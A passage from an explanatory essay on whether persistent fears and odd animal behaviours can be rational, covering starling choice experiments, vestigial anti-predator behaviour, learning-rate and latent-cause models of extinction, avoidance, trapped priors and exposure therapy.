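MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. Following Daniel Dennett, they distinguish agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from one another. A species may evolve thicker fur in a cold climate, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. One can then measure how quickly a response adapts, how well, and to what kinds of change. The woman might replan her route within a minute of hearing about a new dog on it, but her terror might take weeks of treatment to weaken.

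### The trapped wasp

A wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. Rogers, in *Goal-directedness*, uses this case to show what goes wrong when we infer an animal's goal from the results of its behaviour. If we suppose that the wasp wants sugar, we predict that it will fly to the bait, but not that it will stay there. We could predict both by supposing that it wants to be trapped, so that explanation fits better, even though hardly anyone would believe it.

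Rogers solves this by describing both the wasp's goal and its mistaken picture of the world. The wasp wants to take food back to its nest, and it overestimates its chances of escaping the trap. This explains its behaviour just as well, and also fits what wasps do at flowers and other food sources.

The same approach makes sense of an animal that refuses perfectly good berries because it can't tell them from poisonous ones. In Rogers's example, a sweet berry is worth 2 points and a poisonous one loses 100. If a proportion *p* of the berries are poisonous, eating one at random is worth

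$$2(1-p) - 100p = 2 - 102p$$

which is negative whenever *p* is above about 2 per cent. An observer who can tell the berries apart sees an animal turning down good food, but the animal is choosing well given what it can see.

Rogers suspects that almost any behaviour could be explained by a simple goal if the agent's mistaken beliefs were complicated enough, so an explanation's complexity has to count against it. The simpler explanation for the pigeons is that they peck at things that predict food. If we said instead that they want food and mistakenly believe that pecking brings it, we would also have to explain why so many lost meals failed to correct the belief.

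The obvious goal-directed explanation is that the woman crosses because she wants to avoid being bitten and believes the spaniel is dangerous. But then convincing her that it is harmless should stop her crossing, and she already seems convinced. The explanation therefore requires a second belief about dogs that her conscious knowledge doesn't correct. If she crosses to escape her own terror instead, she needs no mistaken belief, because she is right that getting away from the dog will make her feel better.

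## Which past environment counts, and can the claim be tested?

Past environments are often as hard to observe as hidden beliefs, and we can explain almost any behaviour by inventing either one. Someone who always walked up to growling dogs would be following a good rule if growling dogs had once guarded food and silent ones had bitten. If we can invent a past like this for every odd habit, we learn nothing about a habit by calling it rational relative to its past.

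Kacelnik's definition of B-rationality is open to this charge because its phrase "a relevant set of circumstances" is vague. He acknowledged part of the problem in slides on the Cogito Foundation's website. Listing the snags of B-rationality, he wrote that evolutionary theory predicts it "only for average past circumstances, not for every present problem".

But an average depends on which past environments are counted. In the earlier example, fleeing always loses 1 unit, while staying loses an average of 5 units in a dangerous environment and 0.1 in a safe one. Always fleeing is therefore better than never fleeing if more than about 18 per cent of past environments were dangerous. A theorist will call the fear B-rational if they pick a period in which a quarter were dangerous, but not if they pick one in which a tenth were.

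If we count only the environment in which the agent acquired the response, we can rule out some invented environments. This restriction doesn't help much when a response has several sources, as the woman's fear may, or when nobody knows what the environment was like.

### What behaviour alone can reveal

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not settle whether it is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a computer that tries to work out what a person wants from what she does. It has to infer two things at once. One is her reward function *R*, which gives a number for how much she wants each result. The other is her planner *p*, which turns those wants into a policy and includes all her biases and mistakes. The computer sees only the policy *π* that the two produce together:

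$$\pi = p(R)$$

Many different pairs of rewards and decision rules produce the same policy. Suppose crossing the road is worth −1 to the woman, walking past the dog is worth −5, and she always picks the better option. She will cross. She will also cross if the signs of both rewards are reversed and she always picks the worse option.

| Description of the woman | Reward for crossing | Reward for walking on | How she chooses |
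|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to avoid dogs and chooses well | −1 | −5 | Takes the higher reward |
| Wants to meet dogs and chooses badly | +1 | +5 | Takes the lower reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Crosses regardless |

Watching her for longer would not help to tell the two descriptions apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the computer is already given what she would do in every possible situation, and the reversed description predicts the same behaviour as the original in all of them.

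Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning the first description into the second takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The third may be simpler than either, because it only has to list what she does, without separating her aims from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that in any reasonable programming language, some absurd descriptions of this kind are close to the shortest possible.

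They also argue, though they can't prove it, that the description most people would accept is much longer. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still treats this difficulty as a basic limit on inferring rewards from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar limit in economics, where choices alone don't reveal a person's preferences and beliefs separately. Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward can be treated as known, as with a tennis player who is serving and presumably wants to win the game.

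People constantly attribute aims and mistakes to each other, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. The past is one possible source of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one might redefine many biases as the best use of limited computation in an "ancestral" distribution of environments, and use this to judge which planners are likely.

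They doubt this will work, because it seems extremely difficult in practice and because it wrongly assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution. The second objection is more serious. Selection acts on what animals do, so an ancestor who wanted to be bitten but always acted against that goal would have survived just as well as one who wanted safety and chose well. Even if we knew the ancestral environment perfectly, we could not tell which of them the woman takes after.

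Biologists can avoid this part of the problem. Kacelnik notes in his slides that fitness, unlike utility in economics, is defined independently of the animal's choices. A biologist asking whether the warbler is B-rational therefore knows what to measure, and the open questions are what its past environment was like and which rules it could have followed. Someone asking whether the woman's fear serves her own aims can't use fitness to answer the question.

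Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and had a computer infer what they wanted from their behaviour. When the computer wrongly treated a biased person as rational apart from random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. But when it had the right model of the bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In one example, a rational driver changes lanes in the same way whether or not she likes to go fast, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes to go fast, so her mistake reveals her preference. Some biologists think that animals' mistakes can reveal their past environments in a similar way.

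### Starlings and useless information

A claim that a past environment explains a behaviour is testable if someone can measure that environment without relying on the behaviour. It is also testable if it predicts what an animal will do in conditions nobody has tried, especially if a rival explanation predicts something else. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik took the second approach with wild-caught starlings in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015).

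Each starling chose between two keys. Pecking one led to food 20 per cent of the time, and pecking the other, 50 per cent. The bird had to wait ten seconds either way. The 20 per cent key immediately turned one colour if food was coming and another if it was not. The 50 per cent key also changed colour, but its colour didn't depend on whether food was coming, so the bird didn't know the outcome until the wait was over. The 20 per cent key's signal was useless to the bird because it couldn't leave early or change the result.

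By the end of the first experiment, the six birds chose the poorer key 99.9 per cent of the time and so lost 60 per cent of the food they could have had. They preferred it just as strongly when it gave food only 10 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent they still chose it on about three quarters of trials, and they abandoned it only when it never gave food. They understood the colours, because when they could choose between them directly, they preferred the one that guaranteed food to the uninformative ones, and the uninformative ones to the one that ruled food out.

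Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how predators hunt. A starling that sees its prey escape gives up and looks for something else, so in the wild it never has to wait for food that it knows isn't coming. If its brain therefore ignores such waits when valuing an option, the starling will overvalue the poorer key.

Suppose a predator takes *s* seconds to find prey and *t* seconds to chase it, and ignore the time it takes to eat. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance of catching prey that quickly shows whether it will escape, and *p*<sub>2</sub> the chance of catching prey that doesn't. A predator that abandons hopeless chases will catch

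$$\frac{p_1}{s + p_1 t} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p_2}{s + t}$$

prey per second, depending on which kind it hunts. If it also ignores the time spent searching, these become 1/*t* and *p*<sub>2</sub>/*t*. The informative prey then always looks better, however rarely the predator catches it. With a ten-second chase and the starlings' original odds, the informative prey seems to yield 0.1 items per second and the other 0.05.

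Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the foraging account's predictions on three more groups of starlings under new conditions. For one group, the informative colour appeared only at the end of the ten seconds. On the foraging account, these birds should prefer the richer key, because they spend every wait not knowing the outcome. But if starlings like to know what their final peck will bring, they should still prefer the poorer key. For another group, a colour still signalled that no food was coming, but none signalled that it was. On a rival theory, the signal for food is exciting because it is rare, so removing it should remove the preference for the poorer key. The foraging account predicts that the preference will remain.

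| Group | Foraging account predicts | Rival account predicts | Final choices of the poorer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | Poorer key | Poorer key | 97.9% |
| Information at the end of the wait | Richer key | Poorer key | Under 1% |
| No signal for food | Poorer key | Richer key | 97.7% |

The foraging account was right both times. The birds that had no signal for food preferred the richer key at first, then switched as they learned what the remaining signal meant, so learning made their choices worse. In *Ultimate explanations and suboptimal choice*, Vasconcelos, Machado and Pandeirada (2018) review other tests of the model and report that its predictions have all held. They present such tests as a way to get beyond "retrospective speculation".

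The experiments strongly support the claim that starlings ignore time spent waiting for nothing, but they give less support to the proposed explanation. Nobody measured how often wild starlings abandon prey, and any other theory in which the birds ignore those waits would have made the same predictions. Comparing species that often give up a chase with species that rarely can could test the explanation further.

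Even if the starlings had been free to leave, the poorer key would have been the better choice only if the next opportunity came within about 3.3 seconds, and in the experiment the gap between trials was 25 seconds. The preference would therefore have been a mistake even in many environments where the information was useful. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that wild birds usually meet prey one at a time and seldom have to choose between two kinds. They have some evidence for this, since the time a bird took to accept each key when it appeared alone predicted which key it chose when both appeared. But their reply adds another assumption about an environment nobody has measured.

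### Hunger during training

Experimenters can control an animal's past over a few weeks in a cage, although they cannot rerun its species' evolution. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik did this in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. They studied the decoy effect, in which adding a poor third option changes the preference between two better ones. Economists count this as irrational, and other researchers had reported it in hummingbirds and jays.

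In one experiment, starlings chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one, with both options giving the same amount of food per second of delay. During training, the birds also encountered one of two decoys, both worse than either main option. One decoy provided more food than the other, so birds trained with it ate more overall. If the birds' preferences changed with the decoy, the cause could be either comparison with the decoy or a difference in hunger.

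To separate these explanations, Schuck-Paim and colleagues first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food to match what each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the larger, later reward more strongly when they had eaten less. Another group trained with the decoys and no correction for food. Its preferences moved in the same direction, though the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). In a third group, extra food made up for the difference between the decoys, and the shift disappeared (*p* = 0.68). The decoy's presence at the moment of choice also had no detectable effect.

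Unlike the locusts described earlier, which chose according to how hungry they had been when they learned about each smell, these starlings chose according to how hungry they were when choosing. Their training affected their choices only because they had been fed differently during it.

This is a stronger design than the one with the useless information, because the researchers could set the past conditions themselves and then remove the difference between them. But each decoy group had only six birds, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of comparison. The result also doesn't show that hunger explains the earlier findings in other species. In the jay experiment, birds from one group had collected about 62 raisins before the test and birds from the other about 25. The second group was more willing to go deep into a tube for a larger reward. Having less food stored is a plausible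 explanation, but nobody had controlled for it.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues note that some experiments have found hungry animals more patient and others less patient. A theorist could therefore use hunger to explain a shift in either direction, much as one could by inventing a suitable past environment. They recommend controlling for hunger rather than assuming its effect.

### After the predators have gone

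Field biologists can sometimes compare animals that still live with a predator with relatives that no longer do. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) reviews behaviour that selection once favoured but that no longer benefits the animal. One example is the California ground squirrel, some populations of which have lived without rattlesnakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years. These squirrels have lost some resistance to venom, but they still show defences against snakes and are wary even of snake-like sticks. According to *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?*, they can also still tell a rattlesnake from a harmless gopher snake.

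Other ground squirrels still live among the snakes, so we don't have to guess at the past environment. An observer who knew nothing about those populations would find the fear of sticks very strange. The behaviour has changed somewhat, though. *Physiological Stress Integrates Resistance to Rattlesnake Venom* reports that squirrels from places with few rattlesnakes approach snakes more readily and spend longer confronting them than squirrels from places with many.

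Old defences can also persist after a known change in the environment. Researchers moved guppies in Trinidad to a habitat with few predators. Sixteen years later, after about 50 generations, the males had become brighter, but the fish still swam in schools as before. Some rattlesnakes on the island of Santa Catalina have only the remnant of a rattle, yet they still silently shake their tails at people who threaten them.

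Rayner and colleagues suggest several reasons why behaviour may outlast the physical traits that go with it. An animal has to build and maintain resistance to venom all the time, but it shows fear of snakes only when it meets one or something like one. Where there are no snakes, the fear does almost no harm, so selection against it is weak. Different behaviours may also depend on the same genes or brain circuits, which makes it hard to lose one without the others. These explanations would apply equally well to a defence that had been only fairly good. The survival of an old response is therefore evidence that it once helped, but not that it was ever the best rule available.

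The pronghorn, an antelope-like animal of the North American plains, shows how much can depend on measuring the past. Byers, in *American Pronghorn*, pointed out that it can run at up to 100 kilometres an hour, far faster than any of its present predators, and that it gathers in herds, which those predators hardly seem to justify. He argued that both traits evolved in response to hyenas, lions and cheetahs that died out about 10,000 years ago. National Geographic's *Did False Cheetahs Give Pronghorn a Need for Speed* describes how this explanation became standard, although it rested partly on the assumption that the American "cheetah" ran down its prey.

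Two studies from 2026 have weakened the part about cheetahs. Nautilus' *How the Fastest Land Animal in North America* (2026) reports a comparison of two fossil ankle bones from pronghorn relatives with those of 38 living mammals. Ankle bones are a good indicator of how fast an animal can run. The fossils suggest that the pronghorn's ancestors were already fast more than five million years before American cheetahs existed. Anne Kort, one of the researchers, guesses that speed helped them move between patches of forest as the climate became drier. UC Santa Cruz (2026) then announced that genetic and chemical evidence had shown that the American cheetah was related to the puma and was adaptable, living as far north as the Yukon and eating fish to survive there.

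The explanation could still be partly true. Two ankle bones are a small sample, and a cat that ate fish in the Yukon may have hunted pronghorn further south. Predators could also have kept the pronghorn fast after something else had made it so, and we can't tell from the bones why it forms herds. But for decades the main evidence that a sprinting cat had shaped the pronghorn was that the pronghorn could outrun everything else. The fossils made it possible to test this explanation with evidence that doesn't depend on the pronghorn's present behaviour.

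### When old defences disappear

Animals sometimes lose their defences, and a theory of outdated behaviour should predict when. The biologist Daniel Blumstein proposed that prey will keep their defences against a missing predator as long as some other predator remains. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* explains that animals with several predators are likely to evolve their defences as a package, so one predator can preserve the whole set. Without any predators, the defences may disappear quickly.

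*Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* compares woylies, which are small marsupials, inside and outside two fenced reserves in Australia. One reserve had contained no predatory mammals for 11 years, and its woylies differed considerably in behaviour and body from those outside. The other was seven years old and still contained a native predator, the chuditch, and its woylies were mostly indistinguishable from those outside. Blumstein's hypothesis predicts this pattern, but with only two reserves, the difference between them might have come from their ages or some other feature of the reserves.

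*What Need for Speed?* covers more places. Lizards ran fastest on islands with predatory mammals, slowest on islands with no predators, and at intermediate speeds on islands with only other kinds of predator. The intermediate speeds fit the hypothesis fairly well, though a faster predator may simply require a faster lizard. Most of these islands had been separate for 1,000 to 10,000 years, far less time than the squirrels had spent without rattlesnakes, so time alone doesn't determine whether a defence survives.

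Other results are harder to fit into one pattern. *Responses to terrestrial nest predators by endemic and introduced Hawaiian birds* tested two species that people had brought to Hawaii from places with snakes. The red-billed leiothrix reacted strongly to a model snake, as Blumstein's hypothesis predicts, but the other species responded very differently.

The hypothesis can also become too flexible. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* considers pitvipers that have lived on islands for 11,000 years and still defend themselves like their mainland relatives. On Blumstein's hypothesis, either some predator remains on the islands or the snakes haven't had time to change. A competing hypothesis is that a strong defence will persist if it does little harm to the snakes' survival and reproduction. Either hypothesis can explain the pitvipers' behaviour after the fact. To decide between them, one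 would need to count the predators and measure how much the defence harms survival and reproduction before observing how the snakes behave.

### Skills from harsh childhoods

Psychologists have looked for something similar within a single human life. Growing up with violence, poverty or constant upheaval tends to lower people's scores on tests of memory and reasoning. Bruce Ellis, Willem Frankenhuis and others have proposed that it may also sharpen skills that are useful in those conditions. If so, some of what looks like damage would be an adjustment to the environment the person grew up in.

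One can think of a reason why almost any skill would be useful in a harsh childhood. Switching attention might help a child whose parents are unpredictable, but so might suppressing the urge to answer back. The theory could probably explain whichever skill turned out to be better. Researchers can guard against such after-the-fact explanations by preregistering a study, which means publishing their predictions and methods before they collect the data.

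Researchers might predict, for example, that people who grew up with more violence will be better at learning who dominates whom, but not at learning who is older than whom. A child in a violent home has more reason to keep track of dominance than of age. If these people were better at both, a generally good memory would explain the result just as well. If they were better at neither, the prediction would have failed, and choosing a different skill afterwards would not change that.

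A study like this could include some record of the past environment, which most evolutionary explanations lack. But nobody can assign children to harsh homes at random, so a difference between adults might come from their genes, schooling or present circumstances. A study of adults may also have to rely on their memories of childhood. Even an advantage in one skill would not mean that every response to a harsh childhood was a good one.

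The idea at least suggests a test for the woman who is afraid of dogs. If the bite sharpened a useful skill, she should be better than other people at telling which dogs are about to attack. She is afraid of an elderly spaniel on a lead, which does not suggest that she has this skill.

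## How fast a rational agent should unlearn

Even if the woman's fear once suited her surroundings, she has had thirty-four years to lose it. An agent that never unlearned would go on fleeing long after the danger had passed, but one that lost its fear after meeting a single harmless dog would often get bitten. How long a fear can reasonably last depends on how changeable and noisy the agent's world has been, and on whether the agent gets any evidence that the danger has gone.

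### Choosing a learning rate

The delta rule is one of the simplest ways to learn from experience. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, describe a learner that keeps a single estimate *V* of what to expect. After each outcome *r*, it moves the estimate part of the way towards that outcome:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

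The learning rate *α* lies between 0 and 1. At 1, only the latest outcome counts, and near 0, the estimate hardly moves.

Suppose 5 per cent of dogs attack and a learner has estimated this correctly. The learner watches every dog it meets, recording an attack as 1 and a harmless dog as 0. It keeps its distance while its estimate is above 1 per cent, the threshold in the earlier example.

| Learning rate | Estimate after one attack | Harmless dogs in a row before it stops keeping away | Chance of such a run if 5% of dogs still attack |
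|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 3 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 16 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 6.0% | 161 | 0.03% |

If all dogs suddenly became harmless, the fastest of these learners would relax after meeting three dogs and the slowest after 161. But if nothing had changed, there would still be an 86 per cent chance that the next three dogs were all harmless, in which case the fastest learner would relax by mistake. The woman has met or seen about 10,000 dogs, so in her place even the slowest learner would have stopped avoiding them long ago.

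Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, and volatility, start from a standard formula for the best learning rate. Volatility, *v*, is how much the true value tends to change from one occasion to the next. Stochasticity, *s*, is how widely single outcomes scatter around the true value. If *w* is the learner's current uncertainty about the true value, and all three are variances, the best rate is

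$$\alpha = \frac{w+v}{w+v+s}$$

Each observation reduces the learner's uncertainty and each change in the world adds to it, so the rate eventually settles. With *v* at 1 and *s* at 12, it settles at 0.25. If *v* rises to 6, the rate doubles to 0.5, because old observations go out of date sooner. If *v* stays at 1 and *s* rises to 90, the rate falls to 0.1, because each outcome is weaker evidence. If the world never changes, the rate keeps falling towards zero, so an experienced agent should hardly react to one surprising outcome.

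Real agents have to estimate volatility and noise from experience, which is difficult because both cause surprises. The two differ in that successive outcomes tend to resemble each other after a real change, whereas noise makes them less alike.

Surprises in an animal's past can therefore speed up later learning or slow it down. In an experiment by Geoffrey Hall and John Pearce, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock, and the shock later became stronger. The rats learned about the stronger shock faster if, just before the change, the tone had sounded a few times without a shock. Piray and Daw's explanation is that a sudden break in a reliable pattern suggests that the world is changing. But animals that got food on a random half of trials are used to a few trials without it, so they take longer to give up when the food stops than animals that got it every time. Anselme and Güntürkün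 (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, point out that leopards succeed in only 14 to 38 per cent of their hunts, so a leopard that gave up easily would starve.

Even the present-standpoint view can accept this role for the past environment. Two agents can see the same ten harmless dogs and rightly learn different amounts from them, because their histories give them different evidence about how informative ten dogs are. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* suggests that childhood can shape how volatile people expect the world to be. But people who expect more volatility should unlearn faster, so a stressful childhood would not justify a fear that never fades.

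Piray and Daw suggest that anxious people underestimate noise and so mistake it for change. Fang and Piray (2026) tested this in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, where 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's wandering was the change and the wind was the noise. On average, people learned faster when the bird wandered more and slower when the wind was stronger, as they should. But 349 people learned faster in stronger wind, and they scored higher for anxiety and depression than the 315 who learned slower when the bird wandered more.

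The link between anxiety and failing to allow for noise is weak. Across the whole sample, people's response to noise did not predict anxiety and depression, although a higher learning rate overall did. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity and volatility* (McCoy and Lawson, 2025) reports two similar experiments in which anxious traits had different effects. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants adjusted their learning to volatility but not to noise, so the failure to allow for noise may not be specific to anxious people. In any case, the theory describes people who learn too much from the latest event. It might explain why a single growl would revive the woman's fear, but not why thousands of calm dogs have failed to remove it.

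### What extinction leaves behind

*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews evidence that an animal which stops reacting to a cue still has the original memory, along with a new one that the cue is safe. Extinction therefore doesn't follow the delta rule, under which enough harmless encounters would leave an agent as if it had never been afraid.

Pavlov noticed that an extinguished response can come back after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. A response can also come back in a different place, which is called renewal. In one experiment, Bouton and a colleague paired a cue with shock eight times, then presented it 84 times without shock in a different setting. The animals' fear had gone after about 20 presentations, but it returned when they met the cue in the original setting. Other researchers have found renewal after more than 160 presentations without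 shock, and 100 presentations prevented it no better than 20.

Reinstatement is the return of fear after the harm occurs again without the cue that once preceded it. If a rat has stopped fearing a tone and then receives a few shocks without the tone, it may fear the tone again the next day. In Bouton's experiments, this happened only if the rat had received those shocks in the place where it later heard the tone.

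Drug seeking, like fear, can return after extinction. Hans Crombag and Yavin Shaham trained rats to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then withheld the drugs. Rats that had stopped pressing in a different chamber started again when they returned to the original one, at about the same rate as when extinction began. A later review by Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020), *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning*, also concludes that extinction depends mostly on new learning.

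Researchers still disagree about why the old response returns. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes that during extinction animals learn to inhibit their fear, and that this inhibition decays with time. If so, animals should show less spontaneous recovery when tested somewhere other than where extinction took place. To the authors' knowledge, nobody had tested this prediction.

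Anselme and Güntürkün argue that keeping the old memory is adaptive because conditions in the wild often change back. A flower that a hummingbird has emptied will refill, so the bird should stop visiting it for a while but not forget it. They predict that spontaneous recovery will be stronger in nectar feeders than in desert rodents, which eat seeds that the wind scatters unpredictably.

### When the danger belongs to another situation

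What an animal first learns about a cue usually carries over to new places, while what it learns in extinction mostly stays where it learned it. This could come from sound reasoning, even though it looks like a bias towards fear. When a tone that always came before a shock suddenly becomes harmless, the animal may well have moved into a different situation, which would explain the change.

*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of such reasoning. The learner in the model assumes that hidden situations, called latent causes, produce the events it observes. It expects there to be few causes and each to last for a while. For each cause, it learns separately how strongly the tone predicts a shock. On every trial, it uses Bayes' rule to work out which cause is probably active, and mainly revises what it has learned about that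 one.

As a simplified example, suppose a rat has learned that 90 per cent of tones bring a shock. It then hears several tones without a shock. The chance of a harmless tone is 10 per cent if the old situation continues and, the rat assumes, 50 per cent if the situation is new. If the rat starts out 10 per cent sure that the situation is new, its confidence rises to 36 per cent after one harmless tone, 74 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. From then on, it learns mostly about the new situation, and its knowledge of the old one stays almost intact.

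If the rat returns to the place where it got the shocks, it has good reason to think that the old situation has returned too. The model also explains spontaneous recovery. In Gershman and colleagues' model, each past event has a weight of one divided by the time since it happened. Suppose the learner had one trial with a shock and, a day later, one without. A day after that, the weights are 1/2 and 1, so the chance that the dangerous situation is active is one third. Thirty days after the harmless trial, the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, and the chance is nearly one half. It never exceeds one half, so the model predicts that fear never recovers completely. That fits most experiments, though Gershman and colleagues acknowledge a few apparent exceptions.

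The model's settings were chosen to reproduce the general pattern of known results. Its success shows that this kind of inference could produce the return of fear, but not that rats actually make the inference.

If the model is right, a good learner would remember the dog that bit it and might become wary again in the lane where it was bitten. The woman, however, fears dogs on ordinary streets, where she has seen thousands of calm ones. If she has learned that those streets are safe, she has no reason to treat them like the lane.

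### Avoidance that hides the evidence

An agent that always avoids a threat may get no evidence to use in any of these calculations. In the 1950s, Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a severe shock. After the experimenters turned the shocks off, many of the dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials.

The dogs' persistence looks irrational only to someone who knows the apparatus has been switched off. Like the fox that stops digging, a dog that keeps jumping learns nothing more about the danger. If jumping always prevents the shock, the dog will feel no shock whether the apparatus is on or off, so by Bayes' rule even 500 jumps shouldn't change its estimate of whether it's still on.

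The dog could find out whether the shocks have stopped by staying put once. Suppose a jump lowers its utility by 1 unit and a shock by 100, the dog has 100 trials left, and one test would settle the matter. If the shocks have stopped, testing saves the dog about 100 units, because it can stop jumping. If they haven't, the dog loses about 100 units from the shock. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if the dog thinks the shocks have probably stopped, and nothing has happened to make it think so.

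Peter Lovibond and colleagues found that avoidance keeps fear from fading in people too. Their participants learned that a coloured square predicted a shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. The shocks then stopped. Participants who could still press the button at this stage continued to expect shocks when the experimenters later removed it, while those who had seen the square without the button had largely stopped expecting them.

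Avoidance can also persist after fear declines. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, stopped people from using an avoidance button until they were less afraid. When they could use it again, many did. Clicking took almost no effort, so even a small remaining doubt could justify it. But it also prevented people from finding out that they no longer needed to click.

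This may matter outside the laboratory. Carpentier, Hermans and Scheveneels (2024), in *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning*, gave 655 first-year students an online task in which they could press the space bar to block an unpleasant picture. Students who pressed it more often when a shape warned of a picture tended to report more distress several months later. How quickly students unlearned their fear mostly did not predict distress. The study doesn't show that avoidance caused the distress, and pressing a key in an online task is very different from crossing a road.

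The woman is better informed than Solomon's dogs, because she can watch the spaniel walk past other people.

### Trapped priors

Some people stay afraid even when they do meet what they fear, possibly because their expectations affect what they experience. A woman who is sure that dogs are vicious may mistake a dog's playful leap for an attack and remember that dog as vicious too. The probability that someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence is called a prior. A prior is trapped when it leads the person to interpret contrary evidence as support.

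Suppose she believes that 99 of the last 100 dogs she met were dangerous. She meets another dog, and it wags its tail. She thinks harmless dogs are three times as likely as dangerous ones to do this. The odds that this dog is dangerous therefore fall from 99:1 to 33:1, a probability of about 97 per cent, so she is right to keep away from it. But she also has to decide how to add the dog to her tally.

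| | Dangerous dogs in her tally | Estimated share of dogs that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Before this dog | 99 of 100 | 99.00% |
| If she adds the probability, 0.97 | 99.97 of 101 | 98.98% |
| If she adds her verdict, "dangerous" | 100 of 101 | 99.01% |

After one dog, the two estimates differ only slightly, but they move in opposite directions. A woman who added probabilities would eventually lose her fear if every dog she met wagged its tail, while one who added verdicts would become increasingly certain that dogs are dangerous.

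Critics object that a trapped prior counts the same evidence twice. When a woman who fears dogs meets another one, her low opinion of dogs affects her judgement of it. If she then treats that judgement as a fresh observation, she is using her low opinion as evidence for itself. A Bayesian with a strong prior changes her mind slowly, but she never moves away from what the evidence favours unless she has a reason to interpret it differently. Someone with good grounds for thinking that vicious dogs wag their tails more than harmless ones could rightly become more afraid on seeing a dog wag its tail. Without such grounds, the trapped prior is a mistake in reasoning.

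Saving memory hardly justifies the mistake. The label "dangerous" does take less memory than a probability, and it is all the agent needs to decide whether to run. But she could save almost as much by remembering that the dog wagged its tail and didn't bite, and that record would not make a calm dog count as evidence of danger.

Terror can also strengthen the woman's fear even if she judges the dog correctly. If someone locks her in a room with a large, placid dog, she may spend an hour in panic and learn that being near dogs is horrible for her, which is true. She would be mistaken to conclude that the dog was dangerous. This is one reason therapists often start with pictures of dogs and work up to real ones.

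A good learner may stay afraid because outcomes have been noisy, because it has returned to the place where it was hurt, or because avoidance has kept it from learning whether the danger has gone. In each case, the evidence of safety is weak or concerns a different situation. A person with a trapped prior has better evidence of safety but becomes more afraid, which no learning rate between 0 and 1 would produce. The woman's beliefs don't seem to be trapped, since she probably accepts that the spaniel is harmless. Her terror may be trapped, which could be tested by seeing whether it fades when she stays near calm dogs.

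### Exposure therapy

Exposure therapy is the standard treatment for phobias, and it generally works. In 2008, Kate Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues combined 33 randomised trials of treatments for specific phobias and found that exposure did better than no treatment, placebo treatments and other kinds of psychotherapy. Most phobias therefore can't be completely trapped, because a completely trapped fear of dogs would persist however many calm dogs the person met.

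However, the fear often comes back. Anselme and Güntürkün cite estimates that 19 to 62 per cent of patients who improve with exposure later relapse when they meet the feared thing again. They attribute many relapses to a change of context, as when someone who learned to tolerate a dog in a clinic meets one in a park. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* likewise describes exposure as inhibiting a fear memory without erasing it.

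If safety learning is tied to its context, a reminder of that context should help bring it back. Cody Brooks found that extinguished responses recovered less in animals that encountered a cue from their extinction sessions just before the test. Anselme and Güntürkün also favour letting patients practise some avoidance during therapy, since they will often be able to avoid what they fear afterwards. That might make treatment more realistic, but Lovibond's results suggest that it could also preserve the fear.

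### Attempts to change the original memory

Other researchers have tried to use reconsolidation to change the fear memory itself. Recalling a memory may make it unstable for a while before the brain stores it again, and Ecker and colleagues say their form of psychotherapy works this way. Marie Monfils, working with rats, and Daniela Schiller, working with people, reported that a single reminder of the feared cue ten minutes to an hour before extinction made the fear less likely to return.

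This is puzzling because the reminder is just another harmless presentation of the cue. Gershman and colleagues propose that one harmless tone isn't enough to suggest a new situation. During the pause, the learner keeps thinking about what happened and weakens its old association between tone and shock. The harmless tones that follow then surprise it less, so it treats them as part of the old situation and weakens the association further. On this account, the method works because the surprises are big enough to weaken the association but too small to make the learner infer a new situation.

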